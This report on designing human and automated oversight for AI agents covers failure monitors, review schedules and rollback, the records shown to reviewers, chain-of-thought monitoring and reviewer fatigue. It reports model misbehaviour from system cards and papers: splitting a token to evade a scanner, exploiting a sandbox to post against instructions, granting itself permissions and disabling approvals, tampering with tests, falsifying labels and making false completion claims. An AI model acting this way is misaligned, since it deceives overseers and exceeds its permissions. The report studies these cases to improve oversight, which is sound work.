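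On mathematical problems, this monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while e-valuator caught more of them but much later. Sadhuka and colleagues, however, report that e-valuator stops failed runs earlier than thresholds do. Part of the disagreement may arise because Schirmer and colleagues average delay only over the failures that a monitor catches. A monitor that catches difficult cases late will therefore look slower than one that misses them.

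The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a monitor that used a separate model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions. A monitor that used the solving model's own confidence in its words caught about half. These tests covered mathematics and conversations, not agents that use tools, but they are a reason not to rely on an agent's confidence alone.

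A false-alarm guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. The faulty consent script runs without errors and all the totals match, so a monitor that looks for error messages and repeated attempts would not flag it. The guarantee depends on future runs resembling the calibration runs, so the company should recalibrate when it changes the model or the kind of task.

### Betting that a run will fail

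*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that accumulates evidence from warning signs a person can read in the log. The method learns rules from past runs, such as "at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps", and its monitor fires at any step where at least one rule applies. Successful runs also contain errors and repeated actions, so a single firing is only weak evidence that a run is failing.

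To add up the firings, the method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets at every step that the monitor will fire. Each step multiplies the gambler's money by

exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

Here X is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 if it doesn't, p₀ is a reference firing rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. In the experiment, p₀ was 0.78 and λ was about 0.328. The gambler's money therefore grows by about 6.5% at each step where the monitor fires and shrinks by about 23% at each step where it doesn't.

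These gains and losses balance if the monitor fires at 78% of steps. If it fires no more often than that, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. The system intervenes when the money reaches 1/α, which is $100 for α = 0.01. If the monitor fires at every step, the money reaches $100 in 73 steps.

The actual bound on false interventions is higher than 1%, because the monitor may fire more often than the reference rate in some successful runs. If this happens in a fraction ε₀ of them, the chance of a false intervention is at most ε₀ + α. Learning the rules from data adds further terms to this bound. The proof requires that new runs resemble past runs with the same outcome, and that the monitor's behaviour remains stable when the training runs change slightly. In one of the paper's illustrations, the terms other than α add up to 2%, so the total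 bound is 3% for α = 1% and 7% for α = 5%.

The researchers tested the method with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bugs from real software projects. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on the other 120. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens. Among the runs that continued, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of all 120 runs.

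The false-intervention rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 35%. The monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a run that would fail from one that would succeed. In two runs, it had identical evidence at every step until it stopped both at step 73. In one, the agent kept repeating an edit whose target text could not be found, and the run would have failed. In the other, the agent had changed a default file permission, and the run would have succeeded.

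Chen and colleagues stop runs to save computing, and nobody reviews the decision. A company could use the same alarm to call a reviewer, who could let a good run continue. The alarm's usefulness would then depend on how often the agent fails. In the test, 29 of 32 alarms were correct, largely because 82% of the runs were going to fail. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about one alarm in five would be correct for an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten. The monitor also could not intervene before step 50, so it would never have interrupted the 40-step migration.

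### Requests from the agent

An agent may be the first to notice that an instruction is ambiguous or that a task isn't working, and asking for help then directs the reviewer to a specific problem. But an agent that misreads an instruction without noticing won't know to ask, and Zhou and colleagues found that commercial agents rarely asked for confirmation. An agent that does notice a problem may still have no incentive to ask for help.

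Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, added a compulsory stage for the agent to ask questions to a system for finite element analysis, which calculates how structures behave by dividing them into small pieces. In a demonstration without this stage, they asked a language model to simulate a cube under compression. It immediately wrote a 193-line program for a steel cube with 10 mm sides, although the request mentioned neither steel nor a size. When the stage was included, the agent asked about the size, the material, the load and four other matters before it built anything.

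In MarkovSim, an engineer must approve the problem specification and the plan. While building the simulation, the agent asks for help if it is uncertain, if a decision calls for engineering judgement, or if a step still fails after a fixed number of attempts.

The researchers ran six benchmark problems three times each, which produced 134 review checkpoints, about seven per run. The reviewer approved the work at 79.9% of them and made 27 corrections. All the corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, rather than the operation of the software. One problem needed no corrections in any run, while another needed three or four in every run. At this correction rate, reviews that cost $20 each break even if the average correction saves about $100.

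However, the "proxy engineer" who reviewed the work was an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did the engineering. A fresh copy handled each checkpoint without access to the correct answer, and a supervising agent verified its decisions before relaying them. The results suggest that it is sensible for the agent to handle the software and the reviewer to settle questions of intent, but they don't show that a human engineer would make the same corrections. The total of 134 also counts the agent's own requests together with compulsory approvals, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent chose when to ask.

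Sixteen of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. In one of the two failures, the calculated stress had the right size but the wrong sign, and both the automatic checks and the proxy missed the error.

### Combining requests with a schedule

Scheduled reviews can catch problems that the agent doesn't report. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines scheduled reviews with reviews requested by the agent, in a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection. The agent can request a review by stating why it is stuck. If it makes no request, a review takes place after a set number of steps. The reviewer decides whether the agent should continue or return to an earlier state.

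If the agent continues, the reviewer also gives an urgency score ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the next interval:

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, the next review comes after 8 steps if the urgency is 0, after 6 if it is 0.5, and after 4 if it is 1.

In each experiment, the reviewer was the same language model as the agent. Yu and colleagues compared review triggers on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

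| Trigger | Tasks completed | Reviews per task | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's requests only | 73.43% | 3.68 | 0.86 |
| Fixed schedule only | 74.54% | 6.05 | 0.51 |
| Adaptive schedule only | 72.32% | 6.13 | 0.54 |
| Requests and fixed schedule | 69.00% | 7.79 | 1.17 |
| Requests and adaptive schedule | 76.75% | 7.08 | 0.92 |

An agent with no recovery mechanism completed 67.89% of tasks. The full method did best, but the other results are puzzling. Combining requests with a fixed schedule worked worse than using either alone, and the adaptive schedule alone did worse than the fixed one. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 271 tasks, which would mean the full method completed only six more tasks than the fixed schedule. The evidence for the exact combination is therefore weak. Requests alone achieved most of the improvement with about half as many reviews.

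Across three benchmarks and three models, Yu and colleagues report average success rates 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best competing method. A human reviewer would find the schedule demanding, with about seven reviews in an average run of 42 steps. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent avoids that burden, but it may share the agent's misunderstandings.

### Waiting for an answer

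An agent waits for the reviewer's answer at a gate, or blocking checkpoint, but keeps working at a non-blocking one. Suppose an answer takes ten minutes and the reviewer rejects the work 20% of the time. A gate always delays the agent by ten minutes. Non-blocking review wastes ten minutes of work only when the reviewer rejects it, which averages two minutes per review, plus any time spent cleaning up. Non-blocking review therefore suits reversible work, provided that the agent stops before the next irreversible step if the answer has not arrived.

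The designer must also decide what happens if nobody answers a request. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the system passes the request to a second reviewer or falls back on a safe default. It also recommends tracking the queue's length, which shows when requests are arriving faster than people can handle them.

The formula for the value of a gate helps to choose the default for when no reviewer responds. In the $50,000 example, letting the action through without review carries an expected loss of $100. Waiting for a review leaves an expected loss of $30, plus the cost of the review, assumed to be $20 before counting the delay. Waiting is therefore better if the delay costs less than $50. Delaying the migration email until morning probably costs almost nothing, so the agent should not send it unless a reviewer approves.

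But doing nothing isn't always safe. If the new database starts losing orders after step 34 and the agent asks to switch the website back, the default should be to let it. The company has to choose a default for each kind of request before the agent starts.

### Rollback and staged release

After a rejection, the agent usually has to return to an earlier state, far enough back to remove the cause of the failure but without losing more good work than necessary. Rollback-Induced Reflection first narrows the search to the part of the trajectory that probably contains the cause, then looks for the latest saved state from which the agent can avoid the failure. For the consent fault, this would be the state just before step 14.

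The system must also restore the agent's record of what it has done. Otherwise the agent may rely on work that no longer exists, such as a converted sample that the rollback removed. But the agent should keep the lesson that a blank consent field means no. In the ScienceWorld tests, the agent completed 69.37% of tasks when it rolled back without keeping lessons, 70.48% when it kept lessons without rolling back, and 76.75% when it did both.

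Work is easier to discard before it becomes part of the main result. MarkovSim tries each step on a temporary copy of the simulation and adds it to the main version only after the checks pass. Of the 134 repair attempts in its 18 runs, 117 took place before the faulty step entered the main version. Eight faults reached the main version, and Lei and colleagues report that the agent repaired seven of them. The eighth was a mismatch of units that was discovered only when the agent extracted the results. By then nearly the whole simulation depended on it, and the attempted repair damaged the simulation so badly that the run ended without an answer.

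The company can't recall an email once it is sent, but it can send a mailing in stages. If a faulty mailing to all customers would cause $50,000 of harm, sending it to 4% of them first would cause about $2,000, which is too little to justify a $20 review at p = 0.002. The company can send the first batch without review, look at the replies, and then decide about the rest. This works only if the harm grows with the number of recipients and shows up before the next batch goes out. If complaints take three weeks to arrive, a one-hour pause between batches achieves very little.

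Deletion can also happen in stages. Before step 39, the company can block all access to the old database but keep its contents. Any program that still depends on the database will then fail while the data can still be restored.

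## What reviewers are shown of the agent's earlier actions

A gate's value depends on the record it gives the reviewer. Suppose the company in the migration example has 100,000 customers, of whom 60,000 agreed to marketing, 30,000 refused and 10,000 left the question blank. Because of the faulty script from step 14, the agent is about to email 70,000 people. Before step 35, the company could show the reviewer any of seven kinds of record.

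| Record | What the reviewer can learn | Time to read | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action alone | The text of the email and the number of recipients | Seconds | The fault may lie in an earlier step |
| The full log | Every recorded command and result, including the script | Minutes to hours | One bad line is easy to miss among hundreds of good ones |
| The change in the system's state | 10,000 more customers now count as willing | Seconds, if software picks the right comparison | It gives no cause, and omits acts that change nothing, such as reading private files |
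| The agent's summary | What the agent reports having done, and why | Seconds | It may omit assumptions or claim checks that never ran |
| Another system's summary | A second account of the same log | Seconds | It may repeat the agent's misunderstanding |
| The agent's written reasoning | Why the agent chose a step | Minutes or longer | It may be very short, or give a reason that did not drive the choice |
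| A forecast of consequences | What will probably follow from approval | Seconds to minutes | The forecast may be wrong |

### Choosing records by what they add

Economics has a test of whether an extra record is worth having, called the informativeness principle. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies the hidden action problem, in which an owner pays a worker but sees only the outcome of the work. Holmstrom proved that a further signal allows a contract that is better for both sides exactly when it carries information about the worker's action that the outcome does not.

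In symbols, let a be the action, x the signal the owner already has, and y the extra one. The extra signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action appears only in h and y appears only in g, so once the owner knows x, any given value of y is as likely after careless work as after careful work.

A signal can be informative without describing the worker. In Holmstrom's example, a repairer's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down, and some breakdowns start in a part the repairer does not control. Finding out which part failed improves the contract, because it affects how much an early breakdown reveals about the repairer's effort.

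Suppose there is a 10% chance that the migration's mailing list is wrong. The faulty script copies every record, just as a sound one would, so matching totals leave the chance at 10%. The agent's message that all the records arrived only repeats the totals, so it doesn't change the chance either.

The number of willing customers in each database does help the reviewer judge whether the migration is faulty. Suppose the two numbers agree in 99% of sound migrations and 5% of faulty ones. If they agree, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If they disagree, as 60,000 and 70,000 do, it rises to about 91%.

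A comparison of old and new records can also show what went wrong, if it includes the affected records. One customer in ten left the question blank, so a random sample of 20 records has a 12% chance of containing no blanks. If software instead picks a few records for each possible answer, including blanks, the reviewer will always see how the script treated a blank.

The screen at the step 35 gate should therefore show the email, the number of recipients, the number of willing customers before and after the copy, and a few records for each answer. The reviewer needs to open the script only if something looks wrong. Holmstrom similarly argues that an owner who investigates only after a bad outcome, or at random, still gains useful information and may be better off than one who always investigates, because investigations cost money.

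The principle is a limited guide to screen design because it does not account for the resources needed to obtain and use a signal. Holmstrom notes that it also does not measure how valuable the signal is. It relies, too, on a contract flexible enough to respond to weak evidence. A reviewer who can only approve or reject gains nothing from a record that would never change the decision, however informative it is.

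Holmstrom's proof also uses the first-order approach, a mathematical shortcut that considers only small departures from the intended effort. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) derives a condition that covers large departures too. An agent might make a large departure by skipping the comparison at steps 36–38, rather than doing it slightly less carefully, so the record should at least show whether the comparison ran.

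The negative half of the principle is easier to apply. A record that adds no information to the other records cannot improve the decision, whatever the agent's motives. So a summary drawn entirely from the log is useful only for saving reviewers some reading, and it doesn't help a reviewer who has already read and understood the whole log.

### When the agent's account and its actions differ

A summary of the agent's actions saves the reviewer reading only if the reviewer can trust it. In the formative study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent planning a trip recorded that it had clicked July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. A reviewer who read only the activity list would have approved the wrong date. The screenshot added information because it came from the website rather than from the agent's own account.

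Final reports can be wrong in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation that counts misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as false claims of having completed an action or run a check. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol produced such statements four times as often as Astra. Another evaluation gave the models a task that would normally need a search tool, but made the tool unavailable. Sol's final message omitted that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra's.

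These ratios suggest that the newer model reports its work more honestly, but they don't show how often models misreport their work in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty, and it ran both evaluations without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty.

A summary can also be accurate but leave out an important choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent did not point out to the user, and locate the evidence for them. Such choices include assumptions the agent made because the requirements were incomplete, such as the decision to treat a blank as consent. The agent could truthfully report that it had converted the consent column and never mention the blanks.

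Checking a summary takes work if the evidence is somewhere else. *HANSEL* (2026), which is about checking web agents' work after they finish, notes that users often have to find the relevant passage themselves and work out how it relates to the agent's actions. Linking each claim in the summary to the command and output that support it would make checking easier. Software could then flag a claim such as "compared all records" if the log contains no comparison.

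A second system can write the summary instead, but it should work from the log and the state of the databases. If the second system sees only the agent's report, it can do little more than rephrase that report.

### Harmless steps that add up

Reviewers who see an accurate account of each step can still miss a problem, because some actions are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such failures in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given a limited group monitored access to the model, and paused that access after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured.

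In one case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them while its program was running. The token never appeared in one piece, so the scanner did not detect it.

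The model stated openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner, so a reviewer could have caught it by reading either. OpenAI presents the case as a sequence of acceptable-looking steps with an unacceptable result, and the scanner did fail partly because it checked actions one at a time. It also failed because it didn't check the model's comments or reasoning.

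In another case, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task was a public contest in training a small language model, and the contest's instructions told entrants to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was meant to block outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. A reviewer who saw only the post would have seen what looked like an ordinary contest entry. To recognize that it was wrong, the reviewer would also have needed to see the original instruction and the hour of work that followed.

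OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, which an audit could not have undone.

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

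OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that all the misses were of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it could run, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

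OpenAI reports no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model may not have repeated its original behaviour in the replays. The account is good evidence that checks on single actions can fail, but it doesn't show how much better a whole-trajectory monitor performs.

### What to carry from one checkpoint to the next

People can't reread the whole trajectory at every checkpoint, so they need a short running record of whatever could make a later action harmful. For the migration, the record at the gate before step 39 might look like this:

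| Item | Entry before the agent deletes the old database |
|---|---|
| Instructions and limits | Email only customers who agreed; keep invoices for the tax office |
| Open permissions | Write access to both databases, since step 9; permission to send email, since step 35 |
| Running totals | 100,000 records copied; 60,000 emails sent |
| Unverified claims | "New records match the old" (step 38): the comparison covered only 1,000 records |
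| Approvals and refusals | Reviewer rejected the first mailing list and approved the corrected one |

The unverified claim is the most important entry here because deleting the old database is safe only if the new records are complete, and 99% of them are unchecked. The company could have the gate block deletion until someone resolves every claim the deletion depends on.

The permissions entry shows that the agent can still send email, although the mailing is finished. Permissions left open can also weaken later checkpoints. In a simulation of internal coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the fixes. According to OpenAI, Astra enabled every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and then scheduled the helper. The helper could then use its extra permissions without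 asking anyone.

Running totals can reveal spending that limits on individual actions miss. If purchases under $500 need no approval, an agent can make twelve purchases of $450 and spend $5,400 without needing approval. A $500 limit on the running total would stop it at the second purchase.

The record should include refusals because an agent may try the same thing again in another form, as the model with the split token did. OpenAI tested how models respond when an automatic reviewer blocks a command and tells them not to attempt anything similar. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. Astra never did. A retry is much easier to recognise if the reviewer can see the earlier refusal.

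Reviewers need to know when each approval was given and what it covered. In OpenAI's monitoring tests, some errors arose because the monitor did not have access to a later message in which the user gave approval, or because it misjudged whether approval came before the action. A person who joins a long task halfway through could easily make the same mistakes.

Software should keep this record outside the agent's own memory. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, though training improved this. Many agents also replace a long conversation with a summary, and Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026) observe in *AgentClick* that these summaries often omit content the user needs. If a summary omits the instruction about consent, the agent cannot remind the reviewer of it.

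### Experiments that vary the record

More detail does not necessarily help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The researchers first examined how much the existing display helped people check the agent's work. The display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, and participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then explored three alternative designs and finally tested a new interface on question-answering tasks.

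According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), participants found the basic logs cumbersome, and the new interface improved their confidence more than their accuracy. That is worrying for a gate, because a more confident reviewer may approve faster without catching many more errors. It is also a reason to test displays by planting known faults and counting how many of them reviewers find. Asking reviewers which display they prefer could favour the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues' timing experiment doesn't show which display works best, because it kept the interface the same.

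Experiments on AI monitors separate the types of record more cleanly. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a monitor one of three inputs: the agent's written reasoning alone, its actions and final answer alone, or everything. They asked the monitor a question about the agent's behaviour that they could already answer. One coding task, for example, was impossible to complete honestly, so an agent that passed its tests must have cheated.

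Each monitor's score was the share of true cases it caught multiplied by the share of other cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor, showing it only the agent's reasoning gave much better results than showing it only the agent's actions, and showing it everything generally worked best. Actions often don't show why something happened. In one run of the impossible coding task, the agent tampered with the tests and told the user it had implemented the fix, and its reasoning contained no hint of cheating. In another run, the agent reasoned about how to trick the tests and described one method as arguably cheating.

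Guan and colleagues also found that monitors did better when the agent had written more reasoning. They report, as a preliminary finding, that monitors also did better when they could read the agent's reasoning in response to follow-up questions. The agent's answers still need checking against the log. OpenAI's system card includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When questioned afterwards, it sometimes repeated false claims or withheld corrections.

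### How far to rely on written reasoning

These results suggest that the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, is the most useful record after the full trajectory. But its value varies between models. When OpenAI ran similar tests on Astra in September 2026, with Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most lengths. A monitor that saw everything also did worse on Astra than on Sol, but one that saw only actions did better on Astra.

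The main cause was Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost absent. Much of the gap closed when the researchers compared longer passages, but not all of it. In one test on health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint.

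OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. Among passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. Both results make the absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though neither shows that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work.

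Suppose that 2% of runs involve misconduct, and that a monitor reading the agent's reasoning finds an apparent admission in 60% of those runs and 1% of the others. If it finds none, the chance of misconduct falls to 0.8%. If the monitor finds an admission in only 20% of a newer model's bad runs, the chance after finding none is 1.6%, barely below the original 2%. An apparent admission would still raise the chance to 29%. Reviewers should therefore take incriminating reasoning seriously, but not treat its absence as proof that the work is sound.

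OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Those techniques cannot yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring, which "has no good substitute now", as Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in remarks reported by the technology news site The Stack. For the migration, at least, the reviewer does not need a substitute, because the count of willing customers shows the fault however the agent explains its script.

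### Showing consequences and editing the work

A reviewer who sees only the agent's past actions must work out what approval will lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that the agent simulate several possible futures and show them to the user before the user decides. In the paper's example, an agent planning a trip recommends a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The simulation shows that this option carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids the risk for $50 more, and that another flight goes to a different airport. Without the simulation, the user might approve the first flight and never learn of the others.

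The forecast helps only if it is accurate. At a 30% risk, the later flight is worthwhile if a delay would cost the traveller more than about $167. If the true risk is 10%, the threshold is $500, and many travellers relying on the forecast would pay for protection they don't need. He and Lim warn that language models may invent outcomes, omit important dependencies or be too optimistic. The designer also has to decide how far ahead to forecast, how many alternatives to show and how much detail to include, because increasing any of these gives the user more to read.

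Simulation is more dependable when software can calculate the result. Before step 35, a program can build the recipient list without sending anything and count how many people on it left the consent question blank, but it cannot calculate how many of them will complain. He and Lim's paper is a perspective piece, and they have not tested the idea on users.

AgentClick lets the user edit the agent's work directly. For agents that normally run in a text terminal, it provides a browser page suited to each kind of output. A plan appears as a set of cards that the user can reorder, change or delete. For code, the user sees the proposed command, the affected files and the changes in context, and can approve some changes without accepting the rest. Other pages show the agent's full trajectory and the contents of its memory.

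Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate AgentClick in three walkthroughs. In one, Claude Code planned to train an image-recognition model. In the terminal, the user had to choose a software framework without seeing the later steps, while AgentClick showed the whole plan. The user added instructions to save the model every ten epochs (passes through the data) and to keep the processor busy, and the agent followed them. In another walkthrough, a user changed the tone of an email, and in the third, a user approved an email from a phone while the agent ran on a server. The walkthroughs show that the system works, but Zhuang and colleagues did not run a controlled user study, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people catch more errors.

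AgentClick also depends on the agent to submit its work for review, because it connects to the agent through written instructions. An agent that doesn't follow those instructions could act without opening a review page, so AgentClick doesn't replace gates that software enforces.

Direct editing can also fix a symptom without fixing its cause. If the reviewer removed the 10,000 wrong recipients from the list at step 35 and let the agent send the email, the consent column in the new database would still be wrong, and the next mailing list would include them again. The interface should therefore let the reviewer send a correction back to the step that caused the fault, as well as edit the item on the screen.

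## How well human reviewers perform, and how many reviews they can handle

In the earlier examples, the reviewer at a gate had a fixed chance, such as 0.7, of catching a harmful action. A real reviewer's chance varies with how many requests they have already answered, how rare harmful requests are, and what a machine has told them beforehand.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of people watching instruments, flying simulators or searching medical images. Studies of people supervising AI agents are newer and mostly small.

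### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students on a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

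*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on automation bias, much of it from aviation. It concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found a similar effect in radiologists given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

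A reviewer who reads an agent's message that "all records match" is in much the same position as the students with the aid. The message may be true, but it makes the reviewer less likely to look at the consent column.

### Declining vigilance and rare problems

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Mackworth studied it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) to find out why wartime radar operators missed targets. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step each second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

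This result applies most directly to someone who watches an agent's log scroll past. A gate requires the reviewer to respond, so they can't just stop paying attention. But a reviewer who has done nothing for an hour may also have lost track of the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as a loss of situation awareness, which leaves people least prepared to intervene when they are needed.

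Reviewers also miss more problems when problems are rare, even when the reviewers are not tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a laboratory version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a test where half the cases were cancerous and 30% when the same cases were mixed into ordinary screening work.

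This low-prevalence effect reduces the benefit of a better agent. Suppose the share of harmful requests falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers miss them at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured. Harmful requests that get past the reviewer then fall from 1.6% of all requests to 0.3%, which is about a fivefold drop, even though the agent makes harmful requests a tenth as often.

### Approval fatigue

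Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering many similar requests in a row. The largest experiment on it appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

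The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue cannot explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved the command about 83% of the time. They probably did so partly because each session contained only one dangerous prompt, and partly because they were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic published the study in support of a product change that replaces most prompts with automatic checks, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

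### People supervising agents at work

A person can actively check an agent's work and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in many cases because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. In the migration, recounting the records would be such a check.

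Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Reviewers can also mistake a sensible method for a correct result. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the first of the paper's three studies, 12 people supervised three web tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held two.

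*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking for approval. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions blocked | Total time |
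|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

Standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions referred back to them. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected. People may also have wanted some of these actions, since even when prompted for every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. Another weakness of the study is that assignment was not fully random, because later recruits all went into the standing-rules group.

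### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Careful reviewers would also approve most prompts if nearly all requests were harmless, so these rates alone don't show that people click without reading, although they are often taken as a sign of it.

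If 2 of 200 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects those two and approves 99%. A careless reviewer who rejects two harmless requests instead also approves 99%. Telling them apart requires knowing the share of harmful requests each one rejects, which ordinary usage records don't contain because nobody has labelled which requests are harmful.

The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do not approve everything automatically. This comparison also has limits, because people may reject a plan over taste, while a request to run a test gives them little to disagree with.

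Reviewers also spread their attention unevenly, sometimes for good reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A reviewer who approves file reads without checking them but examines deletions will have a high approval rate and may still catch most of the serious problems. The survey results are self-reported, though, and the confidence of Dissanayake's participants shows how much self-reports can differ from performance.

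*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something needs redirection.

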